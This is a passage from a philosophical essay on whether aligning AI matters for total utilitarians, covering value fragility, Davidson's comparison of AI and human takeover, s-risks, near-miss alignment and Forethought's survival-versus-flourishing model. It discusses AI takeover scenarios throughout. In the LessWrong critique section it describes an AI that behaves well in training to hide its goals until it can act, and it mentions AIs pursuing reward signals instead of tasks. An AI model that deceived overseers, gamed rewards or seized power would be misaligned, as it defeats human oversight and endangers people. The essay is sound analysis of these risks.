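Shah's model assumes without argument that other values are worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had given a reason in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality. Human values have many parts, and losing just one could ruin everything. A civilisation without boredom might replay a single perfect experience for ever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that feed them pleasant illusions,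 and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a busy and successful world in which nobody feels anything.

Barnett expects AIs trained on human data to end up with preferences close to human ones, but if Yudkowsky is right, being close isn't good enough.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind the examples. The closest he has seen is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. Suppose an AI's standard for a good outcome matches ours fairly well in ordinary situations. A very powerful AI would search a huge range of possible arrangements of matter for the one that scores highest by its own standard, and that arrangement is likely to lie far outside the situations where the two standards agree. A high score by the AI's standard would then be no evidence of a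 high score by ours, so we should expect the result to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter.

Sweetness is a small-scale example. In a forest, sweet berries tend to be nourishing, so someone who picks the sweetest will eat fairly well. But a chemist who can make any substance and wants the sweetest one will end up with an artificial sweetener that nobody can live on.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it doesn't include an account of when or why the two standards differ. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who observed that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual among small differences because each removes an entire ingredient. A civilisation that cared a bit too much about comfort and a bit too little about adventure would also differ slightly from our ideal, but people could still have wonderful lives in it.

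### Caring about strange minds

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that fragility matters even to people who would be happy to see the universe full of strange minds and don't need the future to look human. Wanting all kinds of beings to flourish is itself a particular value, which some humans happen to have. Although it concerns others, it comes from us, and other minds won't necessarily share it. We may hope that an alien ant-queen gets what she wants, but this doesn't make her fond of us.

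Soares wants AIs to share the concern for strange minds that he and his critics both have, and he thinks his critics assume that AIs will acquire it automatically. He thinks people misunderstand him as wanting AIs to share his parochial tastes, such as a preference for vanilla ice cream. He also warns against assuming that a future would be valuable just because it is complex. In one of his stories, an AI fills the universe with endlessly varied puppet shows that nobody watches.

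Likewise, a utilitarian counts an AI's happiness equally with a human's, but it doesn't follow that the AI would give anyone else's happiness equal weight. Soares's point doesn't answer Barnett's argument that the happiness of selfish AIs would count too, but how much this matters depends partly on how much more value a mind could produce by trying to produce it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted the narrow claim in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* but objected to the suggestion that AIs would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as our need to trade favours, which AIs might not share. Christiano found the list unconvincing. As Soares paraphrased his reasoning, humans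 are the only minds of this sort we have seen, so we might start with a 50% chance that the next ones will also be slightly kind. The list might lower that estimate to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

A little kindness from an AI could save the lives of people alive today, but it would add much less to the total value of the long-run future. On Bostrom's figures, an AI that left humans a trillionth of the Virgo Supercluster would leave room for 10²⁶ simulated minds, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The AI would use the remaining resources for something else, and if that is worthless, a total utilitarian would consider nearly all the potential value lost. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill that many.

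Some people accept that AIs will want different things from humans but don't think humans should fight to keep control. Christiano attributes a view like this to the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. In his summary, they agree that humans would prefer a future shaped by human wishes, but don't think we should make enormous sacrifices for it or keep AIs as slaves for ever. They argue that our ancestors put up with changes in values they would sometimes have preferred to avoid, and that we benefited. They also think the example of an AI that only makes paperclips is misleading, because a real AI civilisation wouldn't be sterile or uninteresting. The first part of this view is about fairness and sacrifice, and someone could accept it while expecting the AI future to contain less value. Only the point about paperclips supports the neutrality claim, and it needs evidence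 about what AIs would do.

### Are other humans close enough?

One commenter told Christiano that kindness wouldn't survive in an AI that thought hard about its values and then reshaped the universe to fit them. Such an AI might decide that existing creatures had no special claim on it and replace them with better ones. Christiano replied that this was now a prediction about what anyone, including humans, would do after enough thought, and no longer an argument about AI.

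The same difficulty affects the whole fragility argument. If a slight error in values loses nearly everything, other humans' values will fail too, because they don't exactly match yours. If value can survive the differences between people, it might also survive those between people and AIs. Alignment would make little difference in either case. Barnett had said something similar to Shah, arguing that if utilitarianism is so delicate that any large change to the world endangers it, we shouldn't expect future humans to keep it either.

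Carlsmith gives several reasons to take the first possibility seriously. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside machines. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they got their way. The example is particularly awkward for hedonistic utilitarians, many of whom would count such a universe as a triumph. They can't simply borrow Yudkowsky's argument against unaligned AI, because it also applies to some of their own ideal futures.

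Moral theories that agree about everyday life can also recommend very different things when taken to extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. With unlimited power, Alexander suggests, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin and the believers might spend eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even among utilitarians, classical ones want as much bliss as possible, while negative ones, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty universe.

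Thinking harder may not bring people's values back into agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI will start out with conflicting drives and resolve them in some unpredictable way. They argue that an AI can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but that nothing comparable happens when it adopts a bad goal. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans, who also have conflicting drives. Someone who takes the argument far enough may trust only themselves, and eventually only their present self, since reading a book or falling in love could change what they value. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and uses its absurdity to cast doubt on the assumptions behind it. He expects that very many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

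### When a middle position escapes

A middle position is available if human values are fairly close to yours and those of unaligned AIs are much further away. Suppose we could measure the distance between two sets of values, and that other humans are at distance 1 from you and unaligned AIs at distance 5. Call the value of your ideal future 1, and suppose that this value halves each time the distance grows by a certain amount. Everything then depends on that amount:

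| Distance over which value halves | Future run by other humans | Future run by unaligned AIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very fragile) | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 (in between) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 100 (very robust) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the middle row, alignment is worth almost half of the total possible gain. It matters little in the top row, where nearly everyone fails, or in the bottom row, where nearly everyone succeeds. The position therefore avoids the dilemma when value survives the differences between humans but not the larger differences between humans and AIs.

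You don't have to be confident in the middle row. If you give it a 10% chance and split the rest equally between the other two rows, the average gap is about 0.06, mostly from the middle row. The gap is positive in the other rows too, so the dilemma reduces the benefit of alignment but doesn't remove it.

The numbers depend on the AIs being further away. If they are at distance 1.2 instead of 5, the gap in the middle row falls from 0.47 to 0.06. If they are at distance 0.5, because they are more utilitarian than most people, the gap becomes −0.21 and alignment does harm. We therefore can't establish that alignment helps from fragility alone, which only determines how much distance matters. We also have to find out who is further away.

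The way values differ may matter as much as how far apart they are. Human moralities mostly give different weights to the same values, while an AI could lack one of those values altogether, such as any concern for whether anyone is conscious. If different weights usually make the future only a little worse, and a missing value removes nearly everything good about it, that would justify the middle position's numbers, which could otherwise seem chosen for convenience. But people also differ in which values they hold, as Carlsmith's friends show, and an AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing might have picked up all of them.

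Another defence is that most human disagreements don't concern the universe as a whole. According to a comment in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, people's selfish preferences are mainly about how their own lives go. Space is so large that people who want different lives could all have them. The same discussion includes Soares's belief that it shouldn't matter much who shapes the future, because people who did it properly would reach similar outcomes. That would make other humans' values closer to yours than they now seem, but Carlsmith regards such convergence as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also asks why a small share of the universe couldn't satisfy an AI's selfish wishes if it can satisfy people's.

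We also can't judge how good a future is by how strange it looks. *On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* notes that a humanity that had spent a million years growing into galaxy-sized beings would seem as incomprehensible to us as a civilisation of alien AIs, but replies that the human future would seem more meaningful to us in many fairly immediate ways. That may be true, but a total utilitarian needs to know whether the inhabitants live well, and familiarity is only weak evidence of that.

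Fragility also depends on how hard an agent optimises. In the worst cases, a single agent takes over everything and pushes one goal to its limit, which would be frightening even if the agent were human. An AI that optimises less hard might not need such exact values. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, AIs with a tangle of alien drives might still behave safely in new situations, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use despite making mistakes no human would. But this argument is about whether people could use such AIs safely, not what the AIs would do if they owned the galaxies.

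Carlsmith suggests seeing alignment partly as a problem about the balance of power. People with different values already live together without needing to know what the others would do as dictator of the universe. Having many different AIs wouldn't be enough to preserve this arrangement, since a world divided between AIs that make staples and AIs that make thumbtacks isn't much better than a world of paperclips. People who care about good lives also need enough power to protect them, and they may have nothing to bargain with if unaligned AIs become vastly stronger than humans.

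## The case that alignment could lower the chances

An AI that obeyed a single person could leave everyone else as powerless as an unaligned AI would. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI seizing control of the world would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to seize it.

Davidson compares a human takeover with an AI takeover, not aligned AI with unaligned AI in general. People could have aligned AI without anyone seizing power, so even if he is right, his comparison counts against alignment only if aligned AI makes a human takeover more likely.

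### Why a person might be worse

Evolution favoured people who were selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, because they often gained by it. People still benefit from subtler kinds of selfishness, because nobody can watch them all the time or see what they are thinking. Developers have much more control over what they reward in an AI. They can monitor it constantly and reward it again and again for being kind and open-minded. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, though he worries that people may end up rewarding very capable AIs for tricking them.

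He also thinks people are more likely than an AI with strange goals to be cruel on purpose. A human ruler might torture enemies for revenge or pleasure. The AI would have no such motive, and developers will try not to give it one.

Davidson also cites competence, which he calls a very big deal. Whoever controls the future may have to deal with threats and commitments that can't be undone, and a stupid mistake could do enormous harm. An AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely smart. But Davidson admits that a person who followed an AI's advice would do just as well. Anyone who took over the world with aligned AI would have an excellent adviser, so this reason applies only to rulers too proud to take its advice.

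Davidson's main doubt is about how developers will train future AIs. Much of the training may consist of games, programming and research tasks that software marks. This could give an AI a strong wish to make progress every minute and a dislike of doing anything the task doesn't need. If it took over, it might use the stars for something mostly worthless to us. Davidson still expects that some training in kindness would leave such an AI with enough good goals to create a lot of value. He suggests training AIs that write software in simulated companies, where they would have to treat colleagues and customers well.

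### How selection changes the comparison

Most people would never try to take over the world, and the average AI might not either, so we need to know what the AIs that did try would be like.

Suppose we score the values of people and AIs, with higher scores for better values. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1, so we expect AIs to be better, but a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what they will want. If only agents that score below −1 seize power, about 16% of people and 25% of AIs do so. Those people have an average score of about −1.5 and those AIs about −2.8, so the AIs that seize power are much worse than the people who do, even though AIs are better on average.

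The AIs can come out worse even with a smaller difference in spread. If the AIs' spread were also 1, the ones that seized power would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans. The two groups are level when the AIs' spread is about 1.25, and the AIs are worse at anything higher. So someone only a little less sure about AI values than about human ones might prefer a human takeover, even though they expect the average AI to be nicer.

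Davidson presented this selection argument and then corrected it. Whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. An AI with excellent goals might take over because it thinks it would run the world better than we do. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad goals.

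In a numerical example of the correction, the least obedient 16% of each group seize power, whatever their values. If obedience is unrelated to values, the AIs that take over still average 1 and the humans 0. If less obedient agents also tend to have worse values, both averages fall, and the AIs' average falls three times as fast because their values are three times as spread out. Nobody knows how strongly obedience and values would be correlated, but the AIs' average stays higher than the humans' if the correlation is below about 0.33 in both groups, and falls lower if the correlation is above that.

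It may be higher among humans. Davidson expects a person who seizes control of the world to be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). But such people often treat others badly to get something, and someone who already has everything would have less reason to.

### What his critics said

Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Several critics thought he trusted good behaviour too much. An AI clever enough to plan a takeover has a reason to behave well during training whatever it wants, since this keeps it safe until it can act. Developers could then infer little about its goals from its kindness. Davidson also expects AIs to care about things humans can understand, because humans and AIs use similar concepts. A critic answered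 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, has often produced goals quite different from what the trainers wanted.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expected more reinforcement learning to make it hard. His view weakens Davidson's note as a reason to neglect alignment, because extra work changes little if alignment is easy, and if it is hard, the work matters more and an AI takeover is worse. In Davidson's favor, another commenter argued that extra alignment work matters only where people would otherwise have narrowly failed, and that a nearly aligned AI probably keeps some human values.

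Some critics preferred a human ruler because humans need other people, if only to be admired or feared, so a dictator would be unlikely to kill everyone. Others replied that every ruler in history has depended on other people, and that one who didn't might replace them with AIs that were better company. For a total utilitarian, this dispute matters less than it seems, because happy AIs would count too.

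A human takeover might also be easier to recover from than an AI takeover, because people die and change their minds. Davidson answered that a ruler would ask a superintelligent AI how to make their power permanent. His critic agreed, but still thought a human would be easier to outlive or persuade than an AI.

The most important reply for the size of the long-run future was that a dictator may have terrible plans for the people nearby, but few power-hungry people have strong wishes about other galaxies. One commenter therefore imagined a universe that was bad around the dictator and pretty good almost everywhere else. Another objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send out machines to turn every reachable galaxy into stored energy, leaving none for others to live on. Both seem possible. If the first is right, even a cruel dictator might make the future only slightly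 worse by a total utilitarian's standards.

### When alignment would do harm

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods probably make it easier for people to misuse very powerful AI. People can't rely on an AI they can't control to carry out a long plan for a dictatorship. Training an AI to be more helpful also makes it more helpful to people with bad aims, and the same methods can be used by its designers to make it serve only them.

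Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this as a tradeoff rather than an unavoidable dilemma. If an AI were aligned with the goals of everyone whose interests matter, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. People might also align an AI well enough that it won't seize power, without making it a dependable tool for someone who wants to seize power. They think good governance is essential too, since the danger depends partly on who can access and modify the AI.

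How likely would a human takeover have to be before alignment did more harm than good? Say that the best possible future is worth 1, a future in which people share control is worth 0.6, one after an AI takeover 0.3 and one after a human takeover 0.2. These numbers assume that Davidson is right about which takeover is worse. Let h be the chance that aligned AI leads to a human takeover, and assume that unaligned AI always takes over. Aligned AI is then worth

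0.6 × (1 − h) + 0.2 × h,

which is less than 0.3 only if h is above 75%. Alignment is therefore still worth having unless it usually ends in dictatorship.

The threshold is lower if people who share control don't do much better than an AI would. If shared control is worth 0.35 instead of 0.6, alignment does harm once h is above a third. The threshold also drops if dictators might do far worse than waste the stars. With shared control back at 0.6 and a human takeover worth −1, as bad as the best future is good, alignment does harm once h is above about 19%. So a total utilitarian arguing against alignment on these grounds should focus more on whether a human ruler would fill the universe with misery than on which ruler is nicer on average.

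### Would cruelty outlast scarcity?

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that things would probably go well if one person controlled an artificial superintelligence (ASI). It claims that past rulers mostly hurt people out of greed, ignorance or fear of losing power. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, brutalised the people of the Congo for their rubber. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. Most people have at least a little goodwill, and security might bring out more of it over the centuries. The essay puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10%.

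People with different moral views would judge those odds very differently. A total utilitarian could accept a 10% risk of a hell for a 90% chance of a heaven of the same size, but someone who thinks suffering counts ten times as much as happiness would refuse.

The odds may be too generous. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate connected with the essay, one commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something is wrong with their lives, and a ruler who could have any distraction on request might never feel the need to. The commenter compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up. The essay's author accepted that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. Another commenter noted that many safe, healthy people still worry about what others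 think of them, and that a dictator probably would too.

Wealth can't end worries about status, because social rank is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than other people do. Not everyone can be above average, however many galaxies there are. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* adds that people in many past societies valued domination for its own sake, and that one way to prove you have conquered somebody is to force them to act against their will. Someone who wants to dominate others in this way needs unwilling subjects, and advanced technology could supply any number of them.

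The same post also gives reasons for hope. Most people today would prefer others to have good lives, as long as they don't have to give up much themselves, and kind values have become more common over time. When many people share control, the result tends to be more moderate and kinder than what one person picked at random would want. A human takeover would remove that protection, so positional goods are a much better argument against letting one person control aligned AI than against aligned AI in general.

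People can also cause suffering without wanting to, by failing to notice or care. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with our present values could preserve our moral mistakes, perhaps permanently. For example, an aligned civilisation might have enormous numbers of miserable artificial workers if most people didn't believe those workers could feel anything.

### If suffering counts for more

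Total utilitarians think enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. People with suffering-focused views, such as negative utilitarians, give suffering extra weight. According to *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), they fear s-risks from AI more than they fear that AI will prevent a flourishing galactic civilisation. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines s-risks as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

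Suppose an aligned future would contain 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and an unaligned one 2 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. A total utilitarian scores them 90 and −1, and prefers the aligned future. Someone who thinks suffering counts 50 times as much scores them −155 and −148, and prefers the unaligned one. But if the aligned future contained only 2 units of suffering, it would be better no matter how much weight we gave suffering. So caring more about suffering gives someone a reason to oppose alignment only if they also think the aligned future would contain more of it.

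Unaligned AI might create a great deal of suffering. An AI that didn't care about suffering could still build huge numbers of robots and software agents to work for it, and it might give them something like pain if that was an efficient way to guide them. It could also simulate minds and ecosystems in detail for research, with no reason to spare the creatures inside, whereas people would have at least some empathy for them.

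In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik made up numbers for how much suffering to expect from a typical rogue AI and from an AI with human-inspired values. Negative numbers stand for suffering, and the totals are the sums of his figures.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial workers and subprograms | −20 | −30 |
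| Experiments and research simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no figure |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no figure | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | no figure | −15 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | no figure | −3.2 |
| Unlikely ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Ways to reduce suffering not yet imagined | no figure | +50 |
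| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human cruelty plays a surprisingly small part in Tomasik's estimate. He gives sadists 15 units, compared with 100 for simulations that people would run because they like them, such as violent games with conscious monsters. Most such simulations might be harmless, but people could run so many that the harmful ones would add up.

The totals differ by less than a tenth, and Tomasik says his analysis has huge error bars, so the difference is far too small to rely on. He also seems to lean very slightly the other way, since Magnus Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding himself thinks it is unclear which is better. People who want above all to prevent suffering therefore have good reason to be unsure about alignment, but little reason to oppose it.

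### Near misses

An AI that is almost aligned could be worse than one with completely alien goals. A paperclip maximiser would have no particular reason to make minds like ours, but an AI that had learned most of what we care about might make a great many of them and get something important wrong.

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples. In the first, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures it makes have severe mental illnesses. In the second, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then tries to create the worst future it can by human standards, and a more accurate description makes the result worse. Tomasik hopes the second example is unrealistic, and developers could guard against it with careful checks.

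The risk of a flipped sign is a much stronger argument against alignment for someone who cares only about suffering than for a total utilitarian. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, each percentage point of that risk cancels out one percentage point of success, so a total utilitarian should still want to try if success is considerably more likely than a flip. A negative utilitarian has much less to gain from success. Tomasik supposes that the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Preventing all of it would then reduce suffering by only a millionth of the maximum, while a flipped sign would increase it by nearly the whole maximum. If the chance of a flip were greater than one in a million, it would be better not to give the AI a concern for suffering. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that such concern is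 harmful overall.

Commenters on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagreed about how likely near misses are. One argued that, if people survive, the most likely outcome is a near miss with a lot of suffering. On this view, alignment has a "deep pit around the peak". Another replied that failed alignment usually leaves no people. For example, an AI might learn to pursue the signal that marks a job well done instead of the job itself, and it wouldn't need people for that.

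Their disagreement depends on how likely alignment is to succeed and how likely people are to survive if it fails. If alignment succeeds 30% of the time and people survive 5% of the failures, only about one in ten of the futures with people in them is a near miss. The first commenter thought full success extremely unlikely and survivable failures fairly common. If, for example, alignment succeeds 1% of the time and people survive half of the failures, near misses make up 98% of the futures with people in them. The second commenter's reply also leaves out that a universe without people could still be full of artificial minds that suffer.

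Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are the worst kind of failure. An AI with nearly human values might avoid causing the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser's goals wouldn't stop it from torturing simulated people to learn something useful. He expects the risk of a near miss to rise as people begin to make progress on alignment and to fall as they get close to solving it. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far alignment has already progressed.

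He thinks people worried about near misses probably have better options than pushing for either more or less alignment research in general, such as studying how to make failures less harmful. For example, an AI that tries to minimize something, such as cancer, would be much safer to lose control of than one that tries to maximize something, because it would have less reason to fill the universe with anything.

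## The case that alignment alone is not enough

The commenter who asked Barnett which chance was higher had a second objection. If a total utilitarian became convinced that people with aligned AI wouldn't create a flourishing future, that would be awful news, and the obvious response would be to look for another way to get one, perhaps by building something into AIs besides alignment. To the commenter, Barnett seemed to have settled for leaving the outcome to chance, as if people had already tried every possible design. The commenter added that a utilitarian might also take the news as a sign that their own moral views were confused, since people with AI to help them would have turned out not to want what utilitarians want.

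Barnett denied that he was giving up. He said that his essay was about what alignment is worth, and that he was happy to consider other ways of making the future large and flourishing. His reply is fair, because a better option wouldn't make alignment more valuable. But anyone who accepts the neutrality claim should still look for one.

### How a wonderful future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, on Earth or beyond it. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or artificial mind suffers.

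Most people would be delighted with this, but it could have a serious flaw that none of its inhabitants would notice. A hundred billion people is a tiny population if the galaxies could support vastly more, and those already alive have no selfish reason to want a bigger one. They could also be wrong about well-being, and fill their world with friendship and art when only bliss matters, or the other way round. Artificial minds might live tolerable lives as somebody's property when they could have had superb ones. History gives some reason to expect flaws of this kind. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals cruelly, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong.

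Moorhouse and MacAskill compare every future with the best feasible one, which is so good that we would have only a one in ten thousand chance of doing better. They count a future as worth half as much if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. So if common-sense utopia is worth less than half, we should prefer the coin toss to getting common-sense utopia for certain. They admit that this seems bizarre.

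They explain it by suggesting that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as its size and the happiness, freedom and variety of its inhabitants. A low score on one factor would then make the total value low, even if the other scores were high. If a civilisation gets 80% of the way to perfection on each of ten factors, it achieves 0.8¹⁰ of the possible value, or about 11%. Averaging the factors instead would give 80%. A civilisation that was perfect on nine factors and scored 10% on the last would average 91%, but it would achieve only 10% of the possible value.

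Their own toy model multiplies five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. One future in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more, which is about 14 times the value of a future at the 75th percentile (0.034).

These results depend on the factors being independent. Suppose a civilisation has an 80% chance of answering each of ten moral questions correctly, and a single mistake ruins everything. It gets all ten right about 11% of the time if the questions are unrelated, but 80% of the time if one cause decides them all, such as whether people think carefully about morality. The truth is presumably in between. To the extent that mistakes share a cause, people can prevent many of them at once by improving how they make decisions, without knowing what the mistakes would be.

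The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. If a civilisation treats its artificial minds so badly that they would be better off not existing, its growth makes the future worse. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider such futures very unlikely.

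### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures would come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if very few would.

Under total utilitarianism, the value of a future depends heavily on its size, because each additional galaxy of happy beings adds as much value as the last. People could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The value also depends heavily on how people use the galaxies. If the best use of a star creates 100 units of well-being and using it for ordinary happy lives creates 1, a universe full of ordinary happy lives achieves only 1% of the possible value.

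The evidence for such large differences is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy, though they doubt he would have made the trade. A better reason to take large differences seriously is that nobody knows how good life could be for a mind designed to enjoy it. If there is a modest chance that the best lives are hundreds of times better than ours, ordinary happy lives have a much lower expected value than the best ones.

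Someone who finds this fanatical could put an upper limit on how good things can get, so that extra galaxies eventually add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views of this kind are fussy too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, it probably makes no practical difference, because the universe may contain so many civilisations that ours can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, each extra galaxy adds about as much as the one before.

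The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit on good things, and an equal amount of misery gets halfway to a matching limit on bad things. Then a civilisation that fills every galaxy with happiness, apart from one star system's worth of misery, achieves at most half of the possible value. We can avoid this result by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit, which produces an easygoing view. But on that view, if a million galaxies of joy exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

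Readers who would be content with common-sense utopia can reject this argument and still care about alignment. If people with aligned AI would probably create such a world, and unaligned AIs probably wouldn't create anything as good, alignment could secure most of what these readers want. Total utilitarians, whom the neutrality claim is about, can't assume the same. Even so, people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether they would in a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*.

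### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, uses these ideas to compare two ways of improving the future. People can reduce the chance of a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, or they can make the future better if no such catastrophe happens. He introduced the comparison in *Better Futures* (2025), and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives it more carefully.

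Write S for the chance of getting through this century without such a catastrophe, and G for the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. If a catastrophe leaves a value of about zero, the expected value of the future is roughly

S × G.

In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the value of the future if we survive (G) is 10% of a perfect future's, figures he says are close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 0.08, where a perfect future is worth 1. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving S at 80% but making G 100% would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising G from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

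In general, making survival certain adds G × (1 − S), and making the future perfect if we survive adds S × (1 − G). The first three rows of this table use figures from Forethought, and the last two show what happens when survival is unlikely.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value given survival (G) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future given survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
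| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The case for focusing on flourishing weakens as catastrophe becomes more likely, and MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that it fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Catastrophe is the larger problem only when S is lower than G, so its probability would have to be above 90% for someone who puts G at 10%, but only above 50% for someone who puts G at 50%.

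Forethought adds that a world that needs saving may not be promising. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% if it survives, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Someone who has just prevented a catastrophe should put the probability that the world is badly run at 38 ÷ 40, or 95%. The future they saved is then worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% they would have expected beforehand.

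This argument might not hold for AI. If computers can produce a great deal of intelligence from very little computation, an AI takeover is more likely, but the same computers could support more good lives. The worlds most at risk from AI would then be among the most valuable. Forethought thinks this effect is probably weaker, but accepts that people could reasonably disagree.

A more serious objection is that the model measures the size of a problem, not how easily anyone can reduce it. With the 80% and 10% figures, removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe is worth 0.0002. If the same effort removed only 0.01% of the shortfall in flourishing, it would be worth 0.000072, so preventing catastrophe would be the better choice even though catastrophe is the smaller problem.

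There are good reasons to think that improving flourishing is harder than preventing catastrophe. Nearly everybody wants to avoid being killed, and Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone cares as much about how people will use distant galaxies. That makes the problem neglected, but it also means there are few allies, and some people would oppose changes such as legal rights for AIs. A single company can pay for alignment research, but rules about space or AI rights may need agreement between governments.

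MacAskill considers this the weakest point in his case and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. *The case for trying to make good futures better* makes the stronger claim that extra work on flourishing does more good than extra work on reducing existential risk. The ratio of 36 isn't enough to decide between these views without an estimate of how much progress people could make on each problem.

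These arguments don't make alignment neutral. MacAskill counts a takeover by AIs that create nothing of value as a failure to survive, so in his model alignment work raises S, which is good as long as G is positive. The model assumes without argument that such a takeover would be nearly worthless, so it can't refute Barnett. But alignment could still matter if AIs created something of value. If a takeover were worth 1% of the best feasible future and survival under human control were worth 10%, preventing a 20% chance of takeover would gain 1.8% of the best feasible future's value, compared with 2% if a takeover were worth nothing.

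Progress on flourishing would also make alignment more valuable. If G rose from 10% to 50%, removing a 20% risk of takeover would be worth 0.10, five times as much as before. Someone who expects aligned AI to disappoint has a reason to work on raising G.

### Good values or obedience

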